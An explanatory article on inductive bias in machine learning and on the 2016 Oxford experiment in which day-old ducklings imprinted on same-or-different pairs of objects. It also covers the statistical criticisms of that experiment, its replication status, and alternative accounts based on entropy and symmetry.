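# Inductive bias and one-shot learning in newborn animals and neural networks: what the duckling imprinting results imply

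## What is inductive bias, and why does learning from one example need it?

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit its data equally well. The term comes from machine learning, but it applies to any learner, and newborn birds are an unusually clear example. In 2016 two Oxford zoologists reported an experiment in which day-old ducklings watched a single pair of moving objects and later chose between pairs they had never seen. The ducklings tended to follow the new pair that matched the first in whether its two objects were alike or different. Nothing in the first pair shows that this relation is what should be generalised, so the preference for it must come from somewhere else.

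The same-different relation is whether two things are alike, whatever they are. Two red spheres count as "same", and so do two blue cubes, even though the cubes share neither colour nor shape with the spheres. Machine learning researchers became interested in the ducklings because many image-recognising networks had failed to apply "same" to new objects, despite far more training than the ducklings had.

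### Imprinting as a kind of learning

Filial imprinting is the fast, unrewarded learning by which a young bird comes to follow an object it sees soon after hatching. Biologists study it mostly in precocial species, such as ducks and chickens, whose young can move and sense well at birth or hatching. The object is usually the mother in nature, but it can be a coloured box in a laboratory. McCabe (2019), in *Visual Imprinting in Birds*, describes how the young animal follows a conspicuous object, learns its characteristics by mere exposure, and then narrows its social preferences to it. This learning comes readily during a sensitive period, which in chicks and ducklings falls in the first few days after hatching. Imprinting can itself end this period.

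Experimenters can hatch ducklings in the dark and control everything they see afterwards, so any bias a duckling brings to the first object it sees cannot have come from seeing earlier ones. Some of this bias may be a predisposition, which is a preference or readiness to learn that an animal shows without relevant experience.

One-shot learning is learning something that carries over to new cases from a single example. Visual imprinting is not instantaneous, as McCabe (2026) stresses in *Filial Imprinting*. Fifteen minutes with a rotating, lit-up red box or blue cylinder gave chicks a preference for that object which lasted at least two days. An hour gave a preference about as strong, but more resistant to later exposure to the other object. So a bird's single example is one object, or one pair of objects, seen for many minutes and from many angles. Comparing a duckling with a neural network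 therefore requires deciding whether to count objects or views, because a network's examples are usually counted in images.

### One pair of red spheres

Suppose the duckling sees two red spheres moving together. At least four generalisations fit: follow red things, follow spheres, follow these two objects, or follow things that are alike. If the duckling must then choose between two blue cubes and a blue cube with a blue pyramid, the first three rules favour neither pair, and the fourth favours the two cubes. More time with the red spheres would not help distinguish the rules, because all four fit what the duckling sees.

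Bayes' rule makes the point exact. A prior is an inductive bias written as probabilities given to hypotheses before any data are seen. For two hypotheses h₁ and h₂ and data D,

P(h₁ | D) / P(h₂ | D) = [P(D | h₁) / P(D | h₂)] × [P(h₁) / P(h₂)]

The left side is the ratio of the learner's beliefs in the two hypotheses after seeing the data. The first factor on the right compares how well the two hypotheses predicted the data, and the second is the ratio of beliefs beforehand. If all four rules predict the red spheres equally well, the first factor is 1 for any two of them, so the ratio doesn't change. A learner that considered "alike" three times as probable as "red" before seeing the spheres still does afterwards, and if it considered all four rules equally probable, they remain so.

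Equal prediction is an assumption, and a natural alternative makes generalising harder for the duckling. Suppose the pair on show is drawn at random from the pairs that the true rule allows. In a toy world with four colours and four shapes, there are 16 kinds of object and 256 ordered pairs. "Both red", "both spheres" and "alike" each allow 16 of those pairs, while "these two objects" allows one. The red spheres therefore had probability 1 under the narrow rule and 1/16 under each of the others. A learner that began with equal belief in all four rules now puts 84% of its belief on "these two objects", which carries nothing over to new objects, and about 5% on each of the rest. To generalise, a duckling would need a stronger prior in favour of likeness than it would if all four rules predicted the pair equally well.

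The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the general problem in 1954. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) recounts his argument that the past always contains several patterns, so the advice to extend the pattern into the future does not determine which one to extend.

### Why a learner without bias cannot generalise

*The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (Mitchell, 1980) argues that machines need bias to generalize beyond their examples. Mitchell defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples, a definition that Gordon and desJardins quote and then broaden. He considers a learner that starts with every possible rule and rejects only those that its examples contradict. For any case the learner has not seen, each remaining rule that labels the case "yes" can be paired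 with another that labels it "no" and agrees with the first on every other case. The remaining rules therefore split evenly on every new case, however many examples the learner has seen, and it can classify only those examples.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald give an example with bowls of oatmeal that differ in temperature, colour and smell. Each property has two possible values, so there are eight kinds of bowl. Someone tastes six kinds and wants to predict whether the other two are tasty. Those two can be labelled tasty or not tasty in four ways. Any guess is right about both kinds in one of the four cases, right about one kind in two cases, and wrong about both in the remaining case. Its average accuracy is therefore one half, the same as expected from flipping a coin.

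Wolpert (1996) proved this in general in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. For any two learning algorithms, there are, loosely speaking, "as many" targets on which the first makes fewer errors on unseen cases as targets on which the second does. This holds even if the first algorithm is cross-validation, which chooses whichever method did best on held-out data, and the second chooses whichever did worst. Results of this kind, called no-free-lunch theorems, show that no learner does better on unseen cases than any other when performance is averaged evenly over all possible problems.

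The theorem's conclusion depends on averaging evenly over every labelling of the unseen cases. If all labellings are equally likely, the seen cases give no information about the unseen ones, so Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that the even average assumes learning is impossible. The theorem does not imply that real data look like that. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, denies that he ever advocated the even distribution. He used it as a tool, and in his account a learner's performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems it meets. He does hold that knowing only that the world is uneven gives no guidance on which learner to use in it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that it is up to Wolpert to justify the even average. They keep a weaker claim that needs no average, which is that every learner that works from data alone fails in some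 situation where another would succeed. This claim is much harder to dispute and is enough for the duckling's case.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measure a dataset's structure by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Real datasets compress well, whereas almost all datasets drawn uniformly at random are incompressible. Neural networks are also biased towards simplicity. The researchers reshaped tables of data on advertising clicks and airline delays into images, fed them to networks designed for photographs, and could still prove that the networks would generalise. Even language models with random, untrained weights favoured simple number sequences over complex ones. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that one flexible learner with a preference for simplicity can work in many fields.

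Other results show limits to this. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports cases in four areas, including tabular data and algorithmic tasks, where networks generalised better after a design change let them learn more complex functions. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 6,000 small language models with different activation functions, the simple curves that a network applies to the signals passing through it. Curves tuned on a dataset improved learning on that dataset in all seven cases, but curves tuned on mathematics questions did worse than the standard ones on ordinary language and code. Only 128 numbers carried the tuning from one model to the next, so a very small design change can hold a useful bias. The models had 40 to 120 million weights, and nobody yet knows whether the gains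 last at larger sizes.

A preference for simplicity does not determine which rule a learner should take from the red spheres. "Red", "sphere" and "alike" are all short rules, and which is shortest depends on the language used to write them. Judging likeness also requires a bias. In 1969 Satosi Watanabe proved what he called the theorem of the ugly duckling, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald count as a precursor of the no-free-lunch theorems. It states that if every possible property counts equally, any two distinct objects have as many properties in common as any other two. To find two spheres more alike than a sphere and a cube, a learner must therefore already weigh some properties above others.

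### How many examples a bias saves

For one simple kind of learner there is a formula that connects bias to the amount of data. The learner has a finite set H of hypotheses and picks any one that agrees with all m of its examples. Schapire and Mittal (2013), in *Theoretical Machine Learning*, show that if

m ≥ (1/ε) (ln |H| + ln (1/δ))

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen hypothesis is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new cases. On its course slides the University of Wisconsin–Madison credits the result to Blumer and colleagues (1987).

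In the proof, a hypothesis is bad if it errs on more than a fraction ε of cases. A bad hypothesis agrees with one random example with probability at most 1 − ε, and with all m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the chance that at least one agrees with all m examples is at most |H| e^(−εm). Requiring this bound to be no larger than δ and solving for m gives the formula.

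With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 37 examples for a set of two hypotheses and 169 for a set of 2²⁰, about a million. Each doubling of the set adds about seven examples. With ten yes-or-no features, there are 1,024 distinct cases and 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to label them. Mitchell's unbiased learner admits every labelling, so the formula gives 7,128 examples, about seven times the number of distinct cases.

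*Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning* (Haussler, 1986) explains that bounds of this type guarantee enough examples for the worst case over all distributions the examples might come from. On an easier distribution, a learner can need far fewer. For example, if the only hypotheses are "both red" and "alike", one pair of blue cubes labelled "follow" is enough to choose between them. The proof also assumes that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution, whereas the duckling is deliberately tested on new objects. The formula therefore cannot be used to calculate how many pairs a duckling needs, but it does show why a learner with fewer possible hypotheses needs less evidence.

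*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) distinguishes hard restrictions, which remove hypotheses, from "soft" inductive biases, which keep them all available but favour some. Goldblum and colleagues use a related bound that replaces ln |H| with ln(1/P(h)), where P(h) is the prior probability of the hypothesis the learner ends up with. If that hypothesis holds half of the prior probability, the term is ln 2, the same as if there were only two hypotheses, even when a million others share the remaining half. The learner needs more evidence when one of the disfavoured hypotheses is true.

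Someone or something still has to choose the prior. The hypothesis space must be large enough to contain a solution but small enough to allow generalisation from a reasonable amount of data (Baxter, 2000, *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*). Human experts generally choose such a space by hand. Baxter proposed that a learner could find its own bias by sampling many related tasks and keeping a space that works for most of them.

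### Where the bias sits in a neural network

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower an error score on the examples. Many settings of the weights fit the same examples but give different outputs for new ones. In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) define inductive bias as the factors other than the data that influence which solution the network finds. These factors can come from the architecture, the starting weights, the objective, the training procedure, or data from an earlier round of training.

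A network's architecture is the structure of the formula it computes. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image, so a filter that detects an edge in one corner detects it in every other corner with no further learning. It combines neighbouring pixels first and distant ones only in later layers. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and learns which ones to relate to each other. Two patches at opposite edges can affect each other from the first layer, but the design does not itself encode the order of the patches, so engineers have to add information about where each one belongs.

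According to *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026), the architecture determines which functions a network can compute, and the training method selects one of them. But the architecture also makes some functions more likely than others before training begins, because weights drawn evenly at random produce some functions far more often than others, as *Deep lifts* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work.

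A network trained from random weights starts with no information from any data. Tuning the starting weights on related tasks first, a method called meta-learning, can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. Bencomo and colleagues cite an earlier result in which a network tuned this way learned new linguistic rules from 100 examples, while the same architecture without tuning needed roughly 20,000. In their own experiments, networks learned a concept from five labelled pictures. From random weights, a convolutional network reached 72% accuracy and a plain network with no assumptions about images reached 64%. With tuned starting weights, they reached 84% and 82%. Tuning therefore removed much of the apparent effect of architecture, although every architecture failed badly on tasks far from those used for the tuning.

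The objective is the error score that training lowers. If it includes a penalty on large weights, for example, training will avoid some solutions that fit the examples well. The training procedure determines how large the steps are, when they stop, and how what is learned from different tasks is combined. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025) changed how well their networks generalised by altering the training procedure while keeping the architecture and data fixed.

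Pretraining is broad training on a large body of data before a network is given the task of interest. Image networks are often pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and Gupta and colleagues point out that such a network has processed over a million images before its first same-different problem. Pretraining influences how the network learns the new task by setting its starting weights. This complicates any comparison with a bird hatched in the dark, because a pretrained network that learns a relation from ten examples has also been trained on a million photographs, which may have supplied the bias that let it learn from so few examples.

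## What did the duckling experiment do and find?

In the summer of 2015 Antone Martinho, then a doctoral student at Oxford, and the zoologist Alex Kacelnik set out to learn what a duckling stores when it imprints. Akpan (2016), in *Ducklings make way for abstract thought, Oxford study finds*, writes that they considered whether the duckling stores only a literal picture of its mother or also patterns that do not depend on exactly how she looks. A duckling that stored only a picture should have little reason to prefer one pair of unfamiliar objects to another. Martinho and Kacelnik (2016), in *Ducklings imprint on the relational concept of "same or different"*, reported that newly hatched domesticated mallards preferred the pair that matched the objects they had watched in being the same or different.

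### From hatching to the choice

Live Science's *These Ducks Aren't Lame* reports that the ducklings were first exposed to the objects roughly 24 hours after hatching. Martinho told Smithsonian magazine, for *Defying Stereotypes, Ducklings Are as Clever as They Are Cute*, that the birds had about 12 hours to dry off first. Akpan's figure of one hour is hard to reconcile with either account.

Wright and Kelly (2017) report in *Comparative approaches to same/different abstract-concept learning* that two solid objects hung at the duckling's eye level and moved around the edge of a circular arena for 25 minutes. The duckling then spent 30 minutes in darkness, followed by ten minutes with two new moving pairs, one of identical objects and one of objects that differed from each other.

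In the first of two experiments, every object was red and only the shapes varied. In the second, every object was a sphere and only the colours varied. Half the ducklings in each experiment watched two identical objects, and the other half watched two that differed in shape or colour. The University of Oxford's *Bird-brained?* (2016) gives an example from the shape experiment, in which a duckling that had watched two spheres might then choose between a pair of pyramids and a cube paired with a cuboid. In the colour experiment, a duckling that had watched two green spheres might choose between a pair of blue spheres and an orange sphere paired with a violet one.

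As in the earlier example of the red spheres, only a rule about how the two objects are related favours one new pair over the other. But the real test was less demanding than the imagined one with blue cubes, because only one property changed at a time. Ducklings in the shape experiment still had a familiar colour to follow, and those in the colour experiment had a familiar shape. The experiments did not test whether ducklings apply what they learned about likeness when colour and shape change together.

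The experiment trained some ducklings on pairs of identical objects and others on pairs of different objects. The University of Oxford reported that the ducklings did as well with "different" as with "same", so a general preference for one kind of pair cannot explain the result. If ducklings simply preferred identical objects, regardless of what they saw first, those trained on identical objects would choose correctly and those trained on different objects would choose wrongly, so two groups of equal size would average 50% correct.

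### How an observer turns movement into a preference

The 2016 experiment scored a duckling's choices by counting its approaches to each pair of objects. Martinho, by then publishing as Martinho-Truswell, used the same method in a later study of multicoloured cubes, and *Ducklings imprint on chromatic heterogeneity* (Martinho-Truswell, McGregor and Kacelnik, 2019) explains how it works. An observer watches a video filmed from above and notes the direction in which the duckling moves. The observer divides each full turn of the objects into quarters and counts at most one approach to each stimulus per quarter. A duckling that follows smoothly can therefore get the same score as one that makes many short dashes, up to four approaches per stimulus per turn. In the later study one turn took about 40 seconds, so a ten-minute test at that speed would contain 15 turns and at most 60 approaches to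 each pair.

Whichever pair the duckling approached more often counts as its preference. Scoring this takes some judgement: when two people scored 180 tests in the 2019 study, they agreed on the duckling's preference in 79% and named opposite preferences in 5%. In the rest, one scorer saw a preference and the other saw none. Random scoring errors would pull a group's result towards 50%, so they are more likely to hide an effect than to create one. One of the two scorers did not know which training each bird had received, which protects against systematic errors.

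### The numbers

Live Science reported the counts for both experiments. The last column below gives the probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, if each duckling had chosen by a fair coin toss.

| Experiment | Ducklings with a preference | Preferred the matching pair | Share | Probability under chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 47 | 32 | 68% | 0.019 |
| Colour | 66 | 45 | 68% | 0.004 |
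| Both | 113 | 77 | 68% | 0.00014 |

When the two experiments are combined, a split this uneven would occur by chance about once in 7,000 experiments. Their results also agree closely, which adds some support because they used different birds and objects.

The University of Oxford's press release gave the share as "about three-quarters", and Akpan and Smithsonian magazine repeated that figure. Three-quarters of 113 would be 85 ducklings, eight more than the experiment found. The 95% confidence interval for the combined result runs from about 59% to 76%, so three-quarters is close to the top of that range.

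The count also leaves out 39 birds, since Live Science reports that 152 were tested. These birds probably never made a choice, because in 2019 the same group excluded tests in which a duckling did not move or approached both stimuli equally often. Excluding undecided birds does not tilt the count towards either pair, but the 68% then describes only the ducklings that chose. Of all the ducklings tested, about half preferred the matching pair, about a quarter preferred the other pair, and about a quarter had no recorded preference.

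A small probability under chance can make evidence look stronger than it is. Another way to assess the same counts is to use Bayes' rule to compare how probable they are under two hypotheses. The first is that every duckling chose by coin toss. The second is that some fixed share of ducklings match, with every share from 0 to 100% equally likely beforehand. Under the second hypothesis, all 48 possible results of the shape experiment (from 0 to 47 matches) are equally likely, so 32 matches had a probability of 1/48, or 0.021. Under coin tossing, exactly 32 matches had a probability of 0.0053. The shape experiment therefore favours a real effect by only about 4 to 1, even though the probability of a result at least this uneven under chance, 0.019, is below the usual threshold of 0.05. The colour experiment favours a real effect by about 12 to 1, and the combined count by about 220 to 1. The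 case for a real effect therefore depends heavily on combining the two experiments, and on the head count being the right way to summarise them.

The University of Iowa psychologist Edward Wasserman, whose commentary on the experiment appeared in *Science*, gave Smithsonian magazine three reasons the finding drew attention: ducks are not known for intelligence, the birds were only hours old, and they learned without reward or punishment. Kacelnik said in the press release that, to the team's knowledge, no other non-human animal had learned to tell abstract relations apart without reinforcement.

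### What a group result shows about one duckling

The 68% figure is the share of ducklings that preferred the matching pair, even slightly, not the accuracy of an individual duckling. Two groups of ducklings could have the same share but very different individual accuracy.

If 41 of the 113 ducklings had learned the relation and always followed it, while the other 72 chose at random, on average 36 of those 72 would pick the pair that fit the relation by luck. That would give 41 + 36 = 77 ducklings choosing that pair, exactly the observed number. In this scenario, 36 of the 77 would be lucky guessers, but nobody could tell which ones.

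Alternatively, every duckling could have learned something that only slightly affected its behaviour. If each bird made 21 independent approaches, each with a 55% chance of being towards the matching pair, about 68% of the ducklings would approach the matching pair more often than the other. Every bird would have a bias, but an observer watching any one of them would hardly notice it.

The head count fits both flocks equally well. It supports the claim that watching a pair changed the preferences of ducklings as a group, but it does not show that a typical day-old duckling grasps sameness, or how firmly any one duckling holds to what it learned. To find that out, an experimenter would have to look at how lopsided each bird's approaches were, or test the same bird on several new pairs. During repeated tests, however, the ducklings may begin to imprint on the test objects, because they are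 still in their sensitive period.

### The two criticisms of 2017

Martinho and Kacelnik had made their data available, and Jean-Michel Hupé, a researcher at the University of Toulouse, used them as a statistics exercise for his master's students. He told Gizmodo that he saw problems "right away". In *Comment on "Ducklings imprint on the relational concept of 'same or different'"* (2017), Hupé argued that a more statistically robust analysis called the conclusions into question. According to Gizmodo, his analysis gave a much higher probability that chance alone could produce such a result. He also presented the case as a warning against drawing strong conclusions from this kind of probability alone.

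Animal behaviour researchers Jan Langbein and Birger Puppe published a separate comment in *Science* at the same time. They wrote that for many ducklings the distribution of approaches "is simply random and provides no information about real preferences". They also argued that the effect held for only some of the stimuli, and that a newly hatched duckling would go to whichever objects looked most useful for its survival.

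An invented duckling shows what is at stake. Say it approaches the matching pair 12 times and the other pair 9 times.

The Oxford analysis counts this duckling as one bird that prefers the matching pair, because it approached that pair 12 times and the other pair 9 times. A duckling that approached the matching pair 20 times and the other pair once would also count as one bird.

An analyst who accepted Langbein and Puppe's objection would require evidence from each duckling, and would not count this one as having a preference. If it moved at random, each of its 21 approaches would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as its 12 to 9 would occur 66% of the time. The split would have to be at least 16 to 5 to be statistically significant by the usual standard.

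Hupé wanted a more robust analysis than the head count. One common option is to score each duckling by the share of its approaches that went to the matching pair, so the invented duckling scores 57% and one that split 20 to 1 scores 95%. This can change the overall result. In an extreme case, 77 ducklings might split 12 to 9 in favour of the matching pair while 36 split 16 to 5 in favour of the other. The head count would be the same as in the real experiment, and just as improbable under chance, yet only 47% of all approaches would be towards the matching pair. If the real ducklings that preferred the other pair did so more strongly than the rest preferred the matching pair, the head count would overstate the evidence.

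The Oxford authors replied in *Science*, defending their way of assigning preferences as the right one for their data and design. A good argument for their method is that an analysis that treats every approach as separate evidence may count the same decision several times. A duckling that follows one pair for a whole turn scores four approaches, which may all come from one decision. Martinho-Truswell and colleagues say that dividing the test into quarter turns makes each scored movement independent of the one before, but the division cannot guarantee this. Counting birds instead avoids the problem, because each bird contributes one result however many times it moved.

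A duckling that moves at random is as likely to approach one pair more often as the other. Including such ducklings pulls the group figure toward 50%, so on average they cannot raise it to 68%. Langbein and Puppe may therefore well be right that many individual ducklings moved at random, even though the group effect is real.

A duckling with a real preference can also look as if it is choosing at random. If a bird had a true 68% chance of approaching the matching pair each time, it would reach the 16-to-5 split in 21 independent approaches only about 29% of the time. A strict test of each bird would therefore miss most birds with a preference of that strength.

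The claim that the effect depends on particular stimuli is harder to dismiss. A preference for some shape or colour should cancel out if birds with opposite training saw the same test pairs equally often, but not if the pairs were unevenly distributed or if ducklings could respond to the relation only in certain objects. However, splitting the 113 birds by experiment and training relation leaves only about 28 in each group. Even if 68% of all ducklings truly preferred the matching pair, a group of 28 would show a statistically significant effect only about 44% of the time. Finding the effect in some groups and not others is therefore expected, and does not by itself show that the effect depends on the stimuli.

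The criticisms weaken the claim that the training had an effect less than they weaken the claim about what individual ducklings know. But they also show that the strength of the evidence depends on the choice of analysis. Testing new ducklings would be a better check on that choice than further analysis of the original data.

### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

In February 2017 Martinho told Gizmodo that the team would be "performing the experiment again soon" and that the comments had influenced its plans. Kacelnik had also received a grant for three more years of research on how ducklings learn abstract concepts, as Pembroke College announced in *Professor Alex Kacelnik Wins Leverhulme Research Grant to Continue Research Paper*.

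No direct replication of the 2016 same-different result appears to have been published, by the Oxford group or anyone else. The group's 2019 study tested whether ducklings imprint on how varied an object's colours are, and Monteiro, Hart and Kacelnik (2021), in *Imprinting on time-structured acoustic stimuli in ducklings*, tested imprinting on sounds. Both build on the 2016 result, but neither gave ducklings a choice between a matching pair of objects and a mismatched pair. The promised repeat may have failed, or the team may have moved on to other questions. There is no good basis for choosing between these explanations.

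Other researchers have tended to treat the finding as established. Two months after the critical comments came out, Wright and Kelly wrote that the ducklings had "accurately transferred" the relation to new objects, without mentioning the dispute. In his 2019 review of imprinting, McCabe also accepted the result as evidence that ducklings can encode relations between parts of what they see. Hupé had worried about this, telling Gizmodo that others were already citing the paper without any doubts and that results published in *Science* "have authority".

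Wright and Kelly suggested extending the experiment by letting ducklings imprint on like or unlike pairs, raising them to maturity, and then training them with rewards to judge whether pictures are the same or different. Ducks that had imprinted on a single object, or on their mother, would serve as controls. If the early experience had given the birds a concept they could use elsewhere, they should learn the new task faster than the controls. They might instead carry over a bias, for example by answering "same" too often, or the imprinting might make no difference.

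Simply repeating the experiment would be easier. If the true share of matching ducklings is 68%, about 60 ducklings with a clear preference would give a four-in-five chance of a significant result. If the first experiment overestimated the effect and the true share is 60%, the same chance would require about 200. Monteiro and colleagues used 284 ducklings in their study of sound, so one laboratory could run even the larger experiment. Choosing the scoring rule, the treatment of undecided birds and the statistical analysis before the eggs hatch would also remove most of what the two sides disagreed about in 2017.

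## Did the ducklings learn a relation, and was it from one example?

The popular summary of the 2016 result, that ducklings learned "same" or "different" from one example, needs two qualifications. Two like objects differ from two unlike ones in more than their relation, so the ducklings may have learned one of those other differences instead. They also watched their one example for 25 minutes.

### Variety and symmetry

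Two blue spheres make a less varied and more symmetrical display than an orange sphere and a violet one. A duckling could therefore pick the matching pair by responding to heterogeneity (how varied a display is) or to symmetry, without comparing one object with the other. The Oxford group itself raised both possibilities in 2019 (Martinho-Truswell et al.).

The idea that animals judge variety comes mainly from research on pigeons and baboons. Psychologists measure variety with entropy, a quantity from information theory:

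H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of items in the display that are of kind i. Two like objects are of one kind, so p = 1 and H = −1 × log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Two unlike objects are of two kinds, each with a share of ½, so H = −(½ × −1) − (½ × −1) = 1 bit. Sixteen identical objects have an entropy of 0 bits, and sixteen different ones have 4 bits.

*An Information-Theoretic Account of Same-Different Discrimination* describes pigeons that learned one response to 16 identical icons and another to 16 different ones. When the experimenters later showed them two different icons, the birds consistently gave the response for "same". This mistake makes sense if the birds were judging the variety of the display, measured as entropy, rather than comparing icons. Two different icons have an entropy of 1 bit, which is closer to the 0 bits of 16 identical icons than to the 4 bits of 16 different ones. Across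 three experiments, entropy accounted for 85% of the variation in the pigeons' responses to different types of display, compared with 70% for the number of kinds of icon. Young, Wasserman and Garner (1997), in *Effects of Number of Items on the Pigeon's Discrimination*, also found that adding icons made pigeons more accurate on "different" displays but not on "same" ones. The entropy account predicts this too, because adding identical icons leaves the entropy at 0.

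Baboons behave similarly. In *Same-Different Conceptualization by Baboons* (2001), Wasserman, Fagot and Young found that entropy described baboons' responses to partly mixed displays better than several rival measures. Tests with jittered and blurred icons suggested that the baboons were not relying on how orderly the display looked, which counts against a simple symmetry explanation of their behaviour. In *Discriminating the Relation Between Relations* (2001), Fagot, Wasserman and Young gave two people the same kind of training as their baboons, and the people behaved only partly like the baboons. Human judgements of sameness may therefore involve something more than entropy. In *Mechanisms of same–different conceptualization* (2021), Wasserman, Young and Castro nevertheless concluded that entropy seems to lie "at the root" of the same-different concept.

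Other psychologists think that large displays and pairs test different abilities. In *Learning same and different relations* (2021), Gentner, Shao and colleagues argue that entropy is a property of a whole display, whereas judging a pair requires an animal to represent a relation. Zhu, Hochmann and colleagues note in *Representations of Entropy and of the Relations Same and Different* that animals trained to match 16-item displays do not transfer the skill to pairs, which is one reason to separate the two abilities. On this view, the ducklings' success with pairs would be evidence that they learned a relation.

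That inference is premature because the two tests differed. The pigeons had learned to tell 0 bits from 4, so 1 bit looked like "same" to them. The ducklings had seen only one pair and were tested on 0 bits against 1, so 1 bit was the highest entropy they met. A display of two objects has an entropy of 0 bits if they are alike and 1 bit if they differ, so a choice between a like pair and an unlike pair cannot separate the entropy account from the relational one. The accounts differ over whether the bird takes in the display as a whole or compares its parts.

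The 2016 experiments rule out the simplest version of the variety account, in which ducklings registered only whether one colour or two were on show. That could explain the colour experiment, but every object in the shape experiment was red, and the same share of ducklings (68%) matched. If ducklings judged variety, they must have been sensitive to variety in shape as well as colour, though symmetry would also explain both results.

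It also matters whether a duckling sees two moving objects as separate things. In his 2019 review, McCabe describes the pair as a single stimulus with two halves. He also reports that chicks tend to class two views together when the views alternate every few seconds, but not when they are half an hour apart. The two objects in a pair were in view together for the whole 25 minutes. If the duckling took them for one compound object, "same" and "different" would have been properties of that object, like plain and patterned.

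### The multicoloured cubes of 2019

The Oxford group tested heterogeneity directly by showing ducklings one cube at a time, so there was no second object to compare. Every face of a cube had the same grid of nine coloured squares. The squares were all one colour on a uniform cube, and five colours in a random arrangement on a varied cube. The entropy of a varied cube works out to between 1.9 and 2.3 bits, depending on how evenly the colours are spread, so the two kinds of cube differed about twice as much in entropy as a like pair and an unlike pair do.

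Martinho-Truswell and colleagues divided 36 ducklings into three groups of 12. One group watched three varied cubes for 30 minutes each, and another watched three uniform cubes, each a different colour, for the same time. The control group saw no cubes before testing. After half an hour in the dark, each duckling had five tests of two and a half minutes, in which it could approach a new varied cube or a new uniform one. The researchers rearranged the colours between varied cubes and changed how many squares each colour filled, so ducklings could not rely on a particular pattern or a dominant colour.

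In the first test, 10 of the 12 ducklings that had watched varied cubes preferred the new varied cube. A split at least that uneven, in either direction, would happen by chance about 4% of the time. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to all five tests, which gave these probabilities for the first one:

| What the ducklings had watched | Probability of preferring the varied cube | 95% interval |
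|---|---|---|
| Varied cubes | 82% | 55–94% |
| No cubes | 45% | 19–74% |
| Uniform cubes | 40% | 17–68% |

The difference between the varied group and the other two was barely significant (p = 0.045). The varied group's preference then faded and was gone by the fifth test, while the other two groups became more attracted to the varied cube. The researchers think the ducklings were probably imprinting again on the test cubes. If so, twelve and a half minutes of testing undid the effect of an hour and a half of exposure. The 2016 ducklings had a single ten-minute test, so their scores may also combine a stronger early preference with a weaker later one.

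The researchers advise caution, partly because watching uniform cubes had no detectable effect compared with watching nothing. They suspect that ducklings are naturally more sensitive to varied objects, and note that wild female mallards have varied colouring. Familiar colours are another possible explanation. The varied cubes all had the same five colours, whereas a duckling in the uniform group saw three colours in training and a new one on the uniform test cube. The researchers think familiarity is unlikely to explain the varied group's choice, because that group had already seen the colours on both test cubes. This reply is incomplete because the varied test cube had all five familiar colours, like every training cube, while the uniform one had only one of them. The researchers propose repeating the test without reusing any colours.

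The 2019 result makes the heterogeneity account of the 2016 experiment more plausible, since it suggests that variety can affect a duckling's choice when there is no pair to compare. But it does not reproduce the 2016 pattern. The University of Oxford reported that ducklings learned "same" as well as "different". If they had been responding to variety as the 2019 birds did, "different" should have worked much better. Twelve birds are too few to show that this mismatch is real. If 68% of the uniform group had truly preferred the uniform cube, 32% would have preferred the varied one, which is well inside the interval of 17% to 68%.

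Research on chicks also gives the heterogeneity account mixed support. In *Predisposed and learned preferences for multipoint visual statistics* (2026), Zanon, Lemaire and colleagues hatched chicks in darkness and offered them a choice between patterned textures and random visual noise. The chicks could tell noise from horizontal lines and from a texture of rectangles, so newly hatched birds respond to some properties of a whole image. In another experiment, chicks spent 14 hours with either a texture or noise before choosing between them, and this exposure had no detectable effect on their choice. Those tested with rectangles or L-shapes tended to prefer noise whichever they had seen, which the researchers tentatively attribute to a liking for simpler statistics. Chicks can therefore detect a property of a display without imprinting on it.

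### Gaps between sounds

If ducklings readily imprint on relations, they might also do so with sounds. Monteiro and colleagues tested this in 2021 by varying the length of the silence between two short sounds. A speaker circled above pairs of ducklings for two hours, playing either two snippets of a duck call or two bursts of white noise, with a gap of 0.2 or 1.2 seconds between them. Each duckling then swam alone in a pool between two fixed speakers, while software measured its distance from each. The researchers divided the 284 ducklings into 16 subgroups to test sound and timing separately and together.

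The ducklings strongly preferred duck calls, even after two hours of white noise. When only the gap differed, they leaned slightly towards the familiar gap, but not reliably. One condition closely resembled the 2016 test, because both sounds were new and only the timing matched what the duckling had heard. The researchers considered the effect suggestive but unproven there too.

The researchers offer several reasons why the test might have missed real learning. Judging the length of a silence is harder than judging the length of a sound, ducklings may pay little attention to white noise, and nobody knows which durations they distinguish best. A length of time is also different from a relation of sameness. The result therefore does not contradict the 2016 finding, but it does not support the broader idea that ducklings imprint on whatever relation they encounter. It also shows that a strong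 predisposition can hide what the birds have learned.

### What a choice between two new pairs measures

In a typical imprinting test, a bird chooses between a familiar object and an unfamiliar one. In the 2016 test, both pairs of objects were new, and any familiar colour or shape appeared in both. Memory for particular objects could not favour either pair, so even a weak sensitivity to the relation could decide the choice. Suppose a familiar object adds 10 points to a pair's attraction and a familiar relation adds 1. A duckling with these preferences would always follow the relation when both pairs were new, but if the other pair included a familiar object, it would follow that pair instead. The 2016 test could not distinguish this duckling from one that cares about the relation above everything else.

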